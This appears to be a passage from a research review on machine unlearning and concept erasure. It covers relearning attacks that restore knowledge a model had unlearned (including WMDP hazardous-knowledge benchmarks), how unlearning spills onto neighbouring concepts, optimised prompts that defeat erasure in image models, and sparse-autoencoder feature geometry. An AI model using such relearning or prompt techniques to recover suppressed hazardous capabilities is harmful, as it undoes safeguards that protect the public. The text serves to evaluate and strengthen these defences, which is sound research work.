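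The evidence outside TOFU is weaker. For Harry Potter, Yoon and colleagues compared training on Hu and colleagues' descriptive text with training on trivia about other fictional worlds, written in the same form as the target questions ("What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?"). The descriptive text had little effect, even though it contained full or partial answers to five of the ten target questions, while the trivia greatly improved the model's answers. However, the trivia sometimes raised answer quality above its level before unlearning. Recovery alone can't do that, so the training must also have made the model better at answering questions of this kind.

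In another experiment, the model had unlearned scientific articles, and the target was a passage from a review of two enzymes. Training on sentences that copied the passage's structure, with nonsense in place of the key terms, restored more of the target than training on questions and answers that copied the form of the test. Yoon and colleagues take this to mean that the relearning data must resemble the forgotten text rather than the test. But the nonsense sentences still named one of the enzymes, and the questions and answers did not, so the two datasets differed in subject as well as form.

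Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that form explains only part of the recovery. They unlearned plain statements and retrained on multiple-choice questions, which look quite different, and in the MMLU experiment T and V came from different subjects. Recovery was still at least 88%. T and V were alike in that the same method had suppressed both.

### Why unrelated training can undo an edit

Nobody can see exactly what an edit did to a fact in a language model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies networks small enough to interpret directly. Each has two layers and learns a logical formula, such as one whose output is "true" if inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on, or if inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all on, and so on. Each of these groups of inputs is a clause, which represents a concept. The first layer's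 weights show which neurons detect which clause.

Kodama and colleagues erased one clause, the target, so that the network never recognised it but still recognised the others. They used gradient ascent, a task vector (fine-tuning a copy on the target and then moving the original's weights the opposite way), and distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the old one on the other clauses only. Then they trained each network further on the other clauses alone, and counted it as recovered if it recognised at least 80% of the target's examples within 60 passes through the data. The table gives results for formulas whose clauses share no inputs.

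| Erasure method | Change in the target's weights (cosine distance) | Networks that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.002 or less | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 83% |
| Distillation | about 1 | 0% |

The first two methods had suppressed the clause with a tiny change, and training on unrelated clauses was often enough to restore it. The distilled networks had never learned the clause, which makes them much like reference models, and the same training did not restore it in them.

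Further training might undo a shallow edit simply because almost any disturbance would push the weights back across a threshold. Kodama and colleagues think that the training reverses the edit, because the clauses share neurons and changes that help the others also repair the target. They measured how much of the weights' later movement lay along the line of the original edit. When the training data were unrelated, the average share was between 0.96 and 1, whereas random movement would give about 0.42 for a clause of four inputs. The measure ignores sign, so it would also be high if the weights had moved further from their original values, but the clause became recognisable again, so they presumably moved back. It is harder to say how far this applies to language models, whose concepts are much less separate.

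Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found something similar in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. On forget texts, the first few components, the dominant ones, account for most of the variation, and thousands of minor ones share the rest. Gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of these changes, but much less of the changes along minor components.

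Their analysis, which treats training as approximately linear, gives the recovered share of the change along component k as

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one component, it will have reversed only about 2% along another with a hundredth of the variance.

The remedy is to subtract the average activation and the dominant components before computing the unlearning loss, so that training has to work on the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues call this minor component unlearning (MCU). They tested it with Deeb and Roger's design, together with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the MLP layers away from their original directions. CIR, from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*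 (2025), removes from each update whatever is common to many texts, on the assumption that it has little to do with the particular fact. These are the results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%, and 65.1% on MMLU:

| Method | MMLU | WMDP before relearning | WMDP after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
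| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU does little by itself. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, and adding MCU to it lowers the score after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%. After correcting for guessing, the model recovers about a fifth of its original knowledge with MCU, compared with more than a third without it. Xiao and colleagues prefer to report the gap between the last two columns, which falls from 17.0 points to 5.7, but this exaggerates the benefit because the version without MCU scores below the 25% expected from guessing before relearning begins.

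The dominant components seem to be the ones to avoid. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of middling or random components, the scores after relearning were 36.9% and 37.6%, about the same as without MCU. The number removed can also matter. On WMDP's biology questions, removing only two components gave a score of 36.7% after relearning, worse than the 29.7% without MCU, while removing between four and 32 kept it below 27%.

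### What a relearning test can miss

Dominant components represent what many of the forget texts have in common, which probably includes a shared sentence form. This would connect the results on TOFU with those on WMDP. Unlearning changes what is common to the forget set because that is the quickest way to raise the loss on the whole set. Any later training that relies on the common part will repair it, even if that training is on a different subject.

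A tester who chooses relearning data by subject alone can therefore pass a model that has forgotten very little. On TOFU, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, the model would have passed perfectly when tested with the same-subject set but failed within a few updates on the same-form set. A sounder test would use data that match the forget set in form but not in subject, along with some of the unlearned facts themselves, as in Deeb and Roger's design. It would also repeat the same training on a reference model where one exists.

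Even then, the test covers only knowledge that the unlearning had suppressed. In Deeb and Roger's design, both T and V come from the forget set. Suppose an engineer makes a model unlearn a list of facts about anthrax, retrains it on most of them, and finds that the rest do not return. Without any retraining, the model may still answer every question about a closely related bacterium that was never on the list. In a relearning test on that bacterium, accuracy would be about the same before and after retraining, so the gap that Xiao and colleagues report would be close to zero, as it would be for a perfect erasure.

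## The view that erasure must cover related concepts

An engineer who makes a model unlearn a list of facts about anthrax probably wants a model that can't help anyone turn a dangerous bacterium into a weapon. The listed facts are only examples of what such a person would need. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) reserves "unlearning" for cases like this, in which the forget set is a sample from a larger concept, and uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular training examples, such as mislabelled ones. By this definition, a method that removes only the listed facts has failed at unlearning.

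A list of hazardous knowledge has to be incomplete, as WMDP's is, so an erasure based on it is useful only if it spreads to related concepts that aren't listed. Rinberg and colleagues cite an observation by Fazl Barez and colleagues that models can rebuild a removed capability by combining harmless fragments of knowledge. Erasures do sometimes spread this way. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* describes an earlier finding that unlearning some kinds of harmful response also reduced other kinds that were absent from the forget set. Researchers who hold this view call an erasure complete only if it covers its whole scope, including unlisted concepts.

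### Accuracy lost at each distance

Testing this takes questions at many distances from the target, which RippleBench provides. Rinberg and colleagues define the ripple-effect function of an edit as

R(x) = average of [U(θ, c′) − U(θ′, c′)] over all concepts c′ with d(c, c′) = x

where c is the target, d is a measure of semantic distance, θ is the original model and θ′ the edited one. U is a model's accuracy on questions about a concept. If the original model answers 70% of the questions at some distance correctly and the edited model 55%, R is 15 points there. The result is a curve that shows how much accuracy the edit cost at each distance.

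Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, wrote RippleBench's 352,961 multiple-choice questions. It first named the topic of each biology question in WMDP, which gave 584 topics. For each topic, a search of English Wikipedia returned the 1,000 nearest articles in order of nearness. The model then extracted a few facts from each article and wrote five questions about them. There are about 2,700 questions at each rank. For influenza B virus, the first ten articles include other flu viruses, those between ranks 250 and 500 include herd immunity and DNA sequencing, and those beyond 500 are mostly unrelated, such as one about lists of films.

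The researchers tested eight versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct that others had unlearned and released, including versions made with RMU, ELM and gradient difference. All eight lost the most accuracy near the target, and nearly all recovered farther from it. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly. Gradient difference and TAR, a method designed to resist later fine-tuning, greatly reduced accuracy at every distance, while two methods that work on activations had almost no effect far from the target. Earlier MMLU tests of the same methods had found only minimal losses.

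Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on three more model families (Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B). The curves were nearly identical, and they conclude that the curve depends much more on the unlearning method than on the model. Most of the evidence concerns ELM, since they tested RMU only on Llama and Zephyr, and the other six methods only on Llama. It also matters when training stops. Over eight checkpoints, RMU's accuracy fell steadily, whereas ELM's fell sharply and then partly recovered.

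The far end of the curves is hard to interpret. The released models had unlearned all of WMDP's biology at once, and each question appears at seven or eight distances on average because its article is listed under several topics. An article about flu could rank fifth for influenza and 600th for a plant toxin, and any accuracy lost on it would count at both distances. Some of the damage measured far from one target is therefore close to another. Counting each article only at its shortest distance would remove this effect.

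In human checks of the pipeline, 61 paid workers gave more than 5,200 responses. Given a topic and two articles, one from the ten nearest and the other distant, workers picked the nearer article 85% to 97% of the time. When both articles were distant, they did no better than chance. They also matched excerpts to the right topic 85% to 90% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Workers given the relevant facts answered only 71% to 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% to 48% for those without the facts. The workers saw only easy questions or a parallel set on school subjects, so these checks are weak evidence about the specialist questions.

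The answer key is also unbalanced. The right answer is B or C for 82% of the questions, so a broken model that always chose C would score 44%, while one that always chose D would score 8%. Rinberg and colleagues reply that the original and edited models face the same questions, so the imbalance doesn't affect the difference between their scores. That is true only if unlearning doesn't change a model's tendency to choose particular letters, which seems unlikely for methods that scramble activations.

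### The gap beside the target

Rinberg and colleagues report that unlearned models do much worse on WMDP's own questions than on questions about the nearest Wikipedia articles. They call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. If the gap is real, current methods erase a list of items and leave most of the concept in place.

Part of the gap comes from measuring distance by rank. The first article on a list is the nearest available, but in a thinly covered field it may still be quite distant, and a few of these first articles are about another meaning of the same word. The gap is much smaller when the researchers plot accuracy against cosine similarity instead of rank.

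The two sets of questions also differ in source and style. Specialists wrote WMDP's questions with attackers in mind, whereas a language model wrote the others from an encyclopaedia. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the human checks rule out a flaw in the benchmark, because the quality of the generated questions did not fall with distance. But the checks did not compare these questions with WMDP's. A more direct test would compare WMDP's questions with the 2,466 generated questions about the original topics. Since the topics would be the same, any remaining gap would have to come from the questions' content or style.

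Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, avoided the difference in source by taking everything from one collection of Wikipedia passages. They sorted the passages into ten subjects and made 100 forget sets of 50 passages, each drawn from a single subject. They then applied gradient ascent, NPO and a third method to two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In all six combinations, the model became worst at predicting the forget set, less bad at other passages on the same subject, and least bad at passages on other subjects. For Llama with gradient ascent, they also tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions written from the passages:

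| Questions about | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 points |
| The same subject | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 points |
| Other subjects | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 points |

A gap therefore remains even when the source and style are the same. The forget set lost more than twice as much as the rest of its subject, which lost only 0.7 points more than unrelated subjects. This supports Rinberg and colleagues' conclusion, although the unlearning was weak (the model still answered more than half of the forget set's questions), and gradient ascent has no retain term to protect other subjects.

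Neither study can show why the neighbours survive, because both measure distance with a separate text-embedding model and not in Llama's own feature space.

### When the scope is a category

Scope is easier to agree on for images, because a red car is clearly a car. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) relies on this in its benchmark, SEE (Side Effect Evaluation). The benchmark covers 79 everyday objects in 11 groups, such as vehicles and animals. It describes each object in 64 ways, from "car" to "small red wooden car", for a total of 5,056 prompts. When the target is "car", the scope is the plain car and its 63 variants, and everything else should be unaffected.

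Saha and colleagues applied six methods, including ESD and UCE, to the image model Stable Diffusion and generated four images per prompt. When the requested object was within the scope, a classifier detected it in 93% of images before erasure and in 23% to 34% afterwards, depending on the method. For objects outside the scope, the rate fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%.

Both failures depend on distance from the erased name. Inside the scope, the methods remove the bare name and its closest variants but fail more often on more distant prompts. For example, all six methods erased "bird" but still drew a red bird. Outside the scope, the nearest concepts are damaged most. After four of the methods had erased "cup", the rate for cups fell from 92% to below 10%, and the rate for wine glasses fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%. This pattern would be expected if the effect of an edit fades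 with distance from the words used to train it, regardless of where the category ends. Making such an edit stronger would remove more of the variants but also damage more of the neighbours.

Erasing a whole category by name hardly affected its members. After the methods erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses, bicycles and their variants still produced a vehicle in 91.55% to 95.39% of images, compared with 95.65% before. RECE, which had done best at removing an object's variants, had the highest rate. For seven of the eleven groups, the rate stayed above 80% with every method. Erasure was most effective for "indoor" objects such as books and clocks, where the rate fell from 86% to between 57% and 62%.

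An engineer who knows the members of a category can list them all, but the result depends on whether they are erased all at once or one at a time. When Saha and colleagues erased all 63 variants of "couch" or "teddy bear" in one step, the models still drew couches and bears. Erasing the variants one after another worked much better. In their examples, none of the models could then draw a teddy bear, although those edited with RECE and MACE still produced something like a couch. This comparison measured only how thoroughly the target was erased, and 63 successive edits may well damage the model's ability to draw neighbouring objects more than a single edit would.

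Two other results from SEE affect how to interpret an erasure score. The original model had drawn the objects that seemed easiest to erase (forks, beds and toasters) recognisably in only 37% to 38% of images, compared with at least 95% for cars, couches and teddy bears. Erasure can also change how the model draws unrelated objects. For example, a model with couches erased may draw a blue plant when asked for a blue couch and a potted plant. The second object took on the target's attribute in 35% of images before erasure and in 52% to 61% afterwards.

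### Choosing where an erasure stops

*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied why erasing one word may leave a concept in place. It used ESD to erase "nudity" from Stable Diffusion and compared the model's noise predictions for five words before and after. In the original model, the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" were close together, while those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" were further away. The erasure considerably changed the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" but hardly changed the others. Afterwards, prompts not optimised to defeat the erasure still produced nude images 20% of the time, and optimised prompts did so 76% of the time.

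These words were related but not neighbours, and erasing one barely affected those far from it. The study is small, though, and "impure" is a poor synonym for "nudity". The study also measured distances between the model's outputs, so the distances could be different in its feature space.

AEGIS steers away from the centre of the whole group of words. It searches for an embedding whose predicted noise in the original model is close to both models' predictions for the erased word, and uses that embedding in ESD's target in place of the word. The researchers believe this embedding lies near the centre of the group. With this change, the two rates for ESD fell from 20% and 76% to 6% and 26%. For AdvUnlearn, which already trains against optimised prompts, they fell from 15% and 65% to 1% and 6%.

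It is also possible to cover a concept by describing it in many ways. In a method called TICoE, which Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Text Prompts*, a language model writes descriptions of the target, such as "gothic church" and "church tower", and each training step erases a random weighted average of their embeddings:

e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the averages always lie in the space between the descriptions. A related concept outside that space would be covered only if someone listed it or the erasure happened to spread that far.

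When the target was "gun", optimised prompts succeeded 2% of the time against TICoE, compared with 38% without the averaging. The rate was 12% to 26% in runs with 10, 20, 40 or 50 descriptions, so the 2% may be partly luck. The researchers also checked whether the model could still draw objects that resemble the target or appear in similar settings. It drew a recognisable camera in 93% of images before guns were erased and 92% afterwards. An earlier method that also trains on pictures of the target reduced this to 40%. TICoE could therefore erase guns thoroughly without losing cameras, at least for this pair of objects.

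Other methods redirect the target to a substitute, as UCE does when it replaces an artist's name with "art". The choice of substitute affects how far the erasure spreads. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the erasure method fixed and tried five kinds of substitute for each of ten concepts. Substitutes that overlapped with the target did little damage but left much of the target in place. Unrelated substitutes removed the target more thoroughly but did the most damage, to related concepts and more widely. The best compromise was a sibling, a concept in the same category that lacks the target's defining attributes, such as another breed of dog in place of a corgi. *UnHype* (2026) reports a similar, though small, effect. Redirecting "golf ball" to "a sports ball" preserved golf clubs and putting greens better than redirecting it to an empty prompt.

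SELECT automates the choice. A language model proposes siblings, and the method first discards those that share too many of the target's associations. For blood, these might be words such as "red", "wound" and "stain", which could bring the target back. It then chooses the sibling that fits most naturally into sentences about the target and puts the runners-up on the retain list. The table shows how often a classifier recognised each kind of concept after erasure, averaged over nine targets and using an editing method called SPEED:

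| Substitute | Target | Synonyms and variants | Related concepts | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% | 94.6% |
| General word | 35.6% | 44.1% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
| Chosen by SELECT | 0.5% | 7.6% | 92.5% | 97.0% |

The improvement is large for objects, but when the researchers erased celebrities with MACE, SELECT had a slightly lower combined score than a general substitute (86.3 compared with 87.3), although it removed the celebrities more thoroughly. SELECT also has a narrow scope that includes the target's synonyms but not its siblings. Applied to anthrax, the same rule would protect the other *Bacillus* species.

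*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, January 2026) uses a language model to group the target concepts under a parent, for instance jays, macaws and bald eagles under "bird". The method then erases each group with one shared edit, which changes a weight matrix from W to W + AB. Training changes only A, and B is fixed in advance so that Bx is close to zero whenever x is an embedding of a description of the parent. The edit can therefore suppress the listed birds while the model's output for "bird" stays almost the same.

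They erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four pornographic concepts together. A classifier still recognised the erased objects in 4% of images and the retained ones in 65%, compared with 9% and 51% for MACE. Celebrity erasure was slightly worse than with MACE (7.5% compared with 6.3%). Grouping concepts under shared edits left 5.8% of the targets recognisable, about the same as the 6.0% for separate edits, and needed only a quarter of the storage. The hierarchy reduces the storage needed and protects the parent concept, but it does not extend the erasure to an unlisted bird such as a robin. An engineer who wanted to erase every bird would need the opposite design.

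### Neighbours that someone wants to keep

The main objection to this view is that a model should keep many related concepts. The biology that would help someone make a weapon is close to, and often the same as, the biology that doctors and vaccine researchers use every day. If removing a capability means removing every piece of harmless knowledge that could help rebuild it, a model that is safe by this standard might be useless for medicine.

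Some damage to neighbours may also be unavoidable. *GONE* (2026) points out that any update which changes a language model's internal response to one input also changes its response to inputs close by. This is true of smooth functions in general and has nothing specifically to do with unlearning. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derive a lower bound on the damage for image models. Let κ be the share of the target's region of activation space that other concepts also occupy, and ε the highest probability that any prompt still produces the target. Let L limit how fast the probability of drawing a concept can change as the activation moves. Then the average change in the activations for other concepts is at least

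κ(1 − ε)/L

If the regions overlap at all, perfect erasure without side effects is impossible. The proof assumes that a successful erasure moves every activation in the target's region, whichever prompt produced it. The bound would not apply to an edit that could distinguish a donkey prompt from a horse prompt in some other way.

No existing method seems to do this. Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods on five targets (dogs, cats, horses, bears and castles). On average, no method both removed the target from more than 90% of images whose prompts named it and kept more than 80% of the original model's accuracy on neighbouring concepts. TRUST, which trains only the neurons most associated with the target, came closest, removing the target from 94.2% of images and keeping 76.4% of the accuracy on neighbours. STEREO, which trains against optimised prompts, removed the target from 99.8% of images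 but kept only 18.0% of the accuracy on neighbours.

But many of these neighbours arguably belong to the target. Wang and colleagues chose them by the closeness of their activations. The neighbours of "dog" include puppies and labradors, those of "cat" include kittens, and those of "horse" include mares and foals. Mares alone account for nearly all of the measured overlap for horses (0.78 out of 0.81). STEREO's worst score for preserving neighbours, 1.8%, was for dogs. Anyone who wanted a model that couldn't draw dogs would count the loss of labradors as a success, and so would an evaluator who followed SEE's rule that erasing a category should erase its members. Labelling explains only part of the conflict, because STEREO also ruined the model's ability to draw donkeys, which were not part of the target.

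RippleBench's curves have the same ambiguity. Let p(x) be the share of concepts at distance x that belong to the scope. The curve is then a mixture:

R(x) = p(x) × (average loss inside the scope) + (1 − p(x)) × (average loss outside it)

Suppose half of the concepts at some distance are in scope and the curve shows an average loss of 15 points. The curve would be the same whether the model lost 30 points on the dangerous half and none on the useful half, or the reverse.

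Two evaluators can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same gap in accuracy between WMDP's questions and neighbouring topics. One who wants a model that knows little about any pathogen will see high accuracy on the neighbouring topics as incomplete erasure, while one who wants to protect medical microbiology will see it as good precision. Rinberg and colleagues don't prescribe an ideal curve, because a flat one could be excessive damage in one application and acceptable suppression in another.

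Researchers should settle the scope before training as well as before testing. According to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, how researchers construct the target can change both how much a method removes and how much else it damages, even when the method and the tests stay the same.

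## Do related concepts lie close together?

In measurements so far, the features nearest to a given feature are often related to it, but there is much less evidence that related features are usually near each other. This matters for erasure because an engineer who has decided its scope still has to find the concepts within it. The search would be fairly easy if models stored related concepts close together. The engineer could then find one concept and search outwards from it in feature space, and deleting that concept's direction would also weaken the others.

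### What lies near a feature

Templeton and colleagues provide the best-known evidence for closeness. They compared individual features of Claude 3 Sonnet with the features whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity to them. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco, were near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further out, and tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. An immunology feature was near features for weakened immune systems, flu and vaccines. The same neighbourhood included a separate group for legal and social immunity, which has little in common with immunology except the word "immunity".

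*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that larger SAEs contained more detailed versions of the neighbourhoods found in smaller ones. The smallest SAE, with about a million features, had one feature for San Francisco. The next, with 4 million, had two, and the largest, with 34 million, had eleven. These features were close to the original one, so a search by cosine similarity would have found them.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, found a similar group in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They started from a feature that responds to historical events that harmed many people, and collected 36 of the most similar features from three SAEs for the same layer. GPT-4o described the texts that activated each feature most strongly. All 36 descriptions were of wars, pandemics, natural disasters or other harmful events. The lowest cosine between any two features was 0.28, while the highest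 in a random dictionary of the same size was about 0.1.

The features in this group are much closer together than chance would predict, but not close enough for deleting one to remove the others. At a cosine of 0.28, deleting one direction leaves the other with 96% of its length. Deleting the feature for pandemics could therefore leave the one for wars almost unchanged, even though both belong to the same neighbourhood.

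### Precision and recall

In both studies, the researchers selected features by closeness and then examined what they meant. This can show that neighbouring features are related, but the researchers did not look for related features further away, so the results can't show that related features generally lie close together.

Researchers who build search engines measure precision and recall separately. Precision is the share of retrieved items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that the search retrieved. In feature space, precision is the share of nearby features that are related to the target, and recall is the share of related features that are nearby.

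Suppose an SAE has 100,000 features, 200 of which concern anthrax. An engineer inspects the 20 features nearest to the main anthrax feature and finds that 18 of them concern anthrax. Precision is 90%, but recall is only 9%, because the other 182 anthrax features are somewhere among the remaining 99,980. Checking 500 of those at random would find about one anthrax feature. The neighbourhood would look the same if the SAE had only 20 anthrax features in total, but recall would then be 90%.

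If most concepts in a neighbourhood are related to the target (high precision), removing the whole neighbourhood does little harm to unrelated concepts. Complete erasure requires the neighbourhood to contain nearly all the related concepts (high recall). A picture of the neighbourhood can't show whether it does, because it leaves out any related concepts that lie elsewhere.

Some related concepts may have no feature of their own. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude could list all the London boroughs, but they found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Common concepts were much more likely to have a feature than rare ones. They estimate that an SAE would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The model can still represent a concept that lacks its own feature by combining others, such as "large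 non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City. Specialised hazardous knowledge is probably rare in training text, so a search through neighbouring features could easily miss it.

### Comparisons that include distant features

A fair test has to choose its features without looking at the distances between them. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, did this by grouping features according to when they fire. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features at layer 12 fired in each block of 256 tokens. For every pair of features, A and B, they calculated the phi coefficient:

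φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(a₁a₀b₁b₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which features A and B both fired, n₁₀ the number in which only A fired, n₀₁ the number in which only B fired, and n₀₀ the number in which neither fired. A fired in a₁ blocks and did not fire in a₀ blocks, and b₁ and b₀ are the same counts for B. The coefficient is 1 if the two features always fire together and 0 if they fire independently.

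The researchers clustered the features using φ alone, then again using only the cosines between decoder directions. The agreement between the two sets of clusters was 954 standard deviations above chance. In a second test, a simple classifier predicted a feature's φ cluster from its direction, and did 74 standard deviations better than it did with random directions.

These figures show that the pattern is real, but they do not measure its strength. With 16,000 features, chance agreement is tiny, so even a weak pattern can be many standard deviations from it. For comparison, a correlation of just 0.08 across 16,000 items would be ten standard deviations from zero. The clusters are also very broad. With two clusters, one fired mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English. With three, the English cluster split mainly into dialogue and short messages, and scientific papers. Features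 for anthrax and flu might well both be in the scientific cluster, but so would thousands of features for unrelated science.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, had a language model describe each feature from the texts that activated it most, then used a text-embedding model to turn each description into a vector. For each of 95,206 pairs of features, they computed the cosine between the decoder directions and the cosine between the description vectors. On average, descriptions became steadily more similar as the decoder cosine rose, and the relationship was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs they tested.

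The rank correlation, however, was only 0.42. This measure is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. An average can rise steadily while individual pairs vary widely around it. If the two cosines followed a joint bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.42 would have these consequences:

- Decoder cosine would account for about 19% of the variation in the similarity of descriptions.
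- Given two pairs of features, the pair with the higher decoder cosine would have the more similar descriptions 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.
- Among the tenth of pairs with the most similar descriptions, about a fifth would have a lower decoder cosine than the typical pair.

Some of this scatter must come from the descriptions, since a language model can describe two similar features in different words. The true relationship is therefore probably stronger than 0.42. But an SAE with 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, almost all of them nearly perpendicular. If only one in 10,000 of those distant pairs were related, an engineer who searched for related features by cosine similarity would miss more than 13,000 related pairs.

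*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) provides the best evidence that related concepts lie close together. The study constructed directions for 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. The cosines between these directions were good predictors of the correlations between people's ratings of words on the same scales. The comparison covered the whole set of scales rather than ones selected for being close, so it avoids the selection effect in the neighbourhood studies. But these broad scales apply to almost any word, and specialised facts may be arranged quite differently.

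*From Stories to Features* (2026) describes 1,036 concept directions in each of three models, which researchers derived from contrasts between stories. The arrangement was nearly the same in all three models. When the researchers ranked the other concepts by their cosine with a given concept, the median rank correlation between models was 0.987. Yet the resulting groups combined concepts that the study's own classification had put in different classes. The grouping can therefore be highly consistent across models and still not match the categories that people would use to define the scope of an erasure.

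### Neighbours on other subjects

Lin and colleagues examined individual neighbours at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the same layer that Li, Michaud and colleagues had studied. For each of six features, they listed the three with the nearest decoder directions and the three with the most similar descriptions. These are the nearest by direction for four of them:

| Feature | Three nearest by decoder cosine |
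|---|---|
| Quality, reliability or suitability | Approval; improvement; "best" or "optimal" |
| The name "Robert" | Smoking and health; the name "Robert"; the word "once" |
| Uncertainty and conditional language | Medical procedures; inclusive language; disappointment and frustration |
| Competition and achievements | Structured data; vehicle crashes; serum levels |

The quality feature's neighbours make sense, but the uncertainty and competition features have no neighbours on the same topic. Only one neighbour in the table, the second "Robert" feature, was also among the three features with the most similar descriptions.

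Features with nearly the same description can also behave differently. Lin and colleagues measured how much of the preceding text influences a feature, using an entropy in bits. The uncertainty feature had an entropy of 5.09 bits, the value it would have if about 34 tokens influenced it equally. Another feature, also described as responding to conditional language about possible outcomes, had 1.44 bits, equivalent to fewer than three tokens. The first probably depends on a whole passage and the second on a few words. The researchers give the example of two features for beauty, one that responds to the word and one that responds to a description of something beautiful. Erasing only the feature that responds to the word could leave the model able to recognise beauty in texts that don't use it.

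Features with similar directions tended to depend on similar amounts of text. The three neighbours of the "Robert" feature had between 1.0 and 1.8 bits, close to its own 0.98. At this layer, direction seems to reflect how a feature depends on context, as well as the concept it represents.

Six features are too few to show how common such odd neighbours are. The automatic descriptions may be wrong, and a feature's nearest neighbour may be far away. These neighbours do not contradict the broad clusters that Li, Michaud and colleagues found in the same layer, because a feature's direction can distinguish code from English without distinguishing vehicle crashes from competitions.

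*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that a high cosine does not show that one feature affects the other or that both are active on the same tokens, which is one reason for odd neighbours. In a small language model, Zhang and Wang found a clear case of two features with a decoder cosine of 0.74, one firing mostly on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fired together only seven times in a sample where the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times. Adding either direction to the activation raised the model's score for the same next word by a similar amount. The two features were close because they had similar effects, even though they fired in different contexts.

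Related concepts can also be far apart when they are related through a third concept. *Representational Capacity* (2026) suggests that the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are each closer to a direction for "animal" than to each other. Suppose each has a cosine of 0.5 with "animal" and they have nothing else in common. The cosine between them is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Deleting the "animal" direction would leave each vector with 87% of its length, while deleting the "cat" direction would leave "dog" with 97%.

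### The size of the SAE

The distance between related features also depends on how many features the SAE has. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares features for words that begin with the letter "a" or with particular pairs of letters, such as "ac". The median cosine across 231 pairs in each SAE was 0.14 with 32,768 features and 0.008 with 131,072. The larger SAE also allowed twice as many features to be active at once, so size may not be the only cause. The change might be smaller for features related by meaning rather than spelling.

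Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain how such differences can arise when the language model has not changed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features on GPT-2 Small and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these features carried information that the smaller SAE had missed, while others were finer versions or combinations of features it already had.

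Which features lie close together depends partly on how the SAE combines concepts. In one illustration, a small SAE has separate features for colours and shapes, while a larger one has a single feature for each coloured shape. Suppose the directions for blue, red, square and circle are all perpendicular. In the small SAE, "blue" and "square" have a cosine of 0. In the larger one, each feature points halfway between its colour and its shape, so "blue square" has a cosine of 0.5 with "blue circle" and 0 with "red circle". The model's activations are the same in both cases, but an engineer who searched near a feature would find different neighbours.

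Leask and colleagues found real examples of features that combine concepts by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If these were the only parts, and they were perpendicular and equally strong, the Einstein feature would have a cosine of 0.58 with "Germany" and 0.67 with a feature for a famous scientist from another country. An engineer who erased every feature with a cosine above 0.5 to the Einstein feature would therefore also remove "Germany".

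Larger SAEs can also contain neighbouring features that smaller ones lack. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature in their two larger SAEs and nothing like it in the smallest. He, Shu and colleagues compared SAEs of two sizes and found a Brexit feature at the larger size, while the closest feature at the smaller size concerned historical movements in general.

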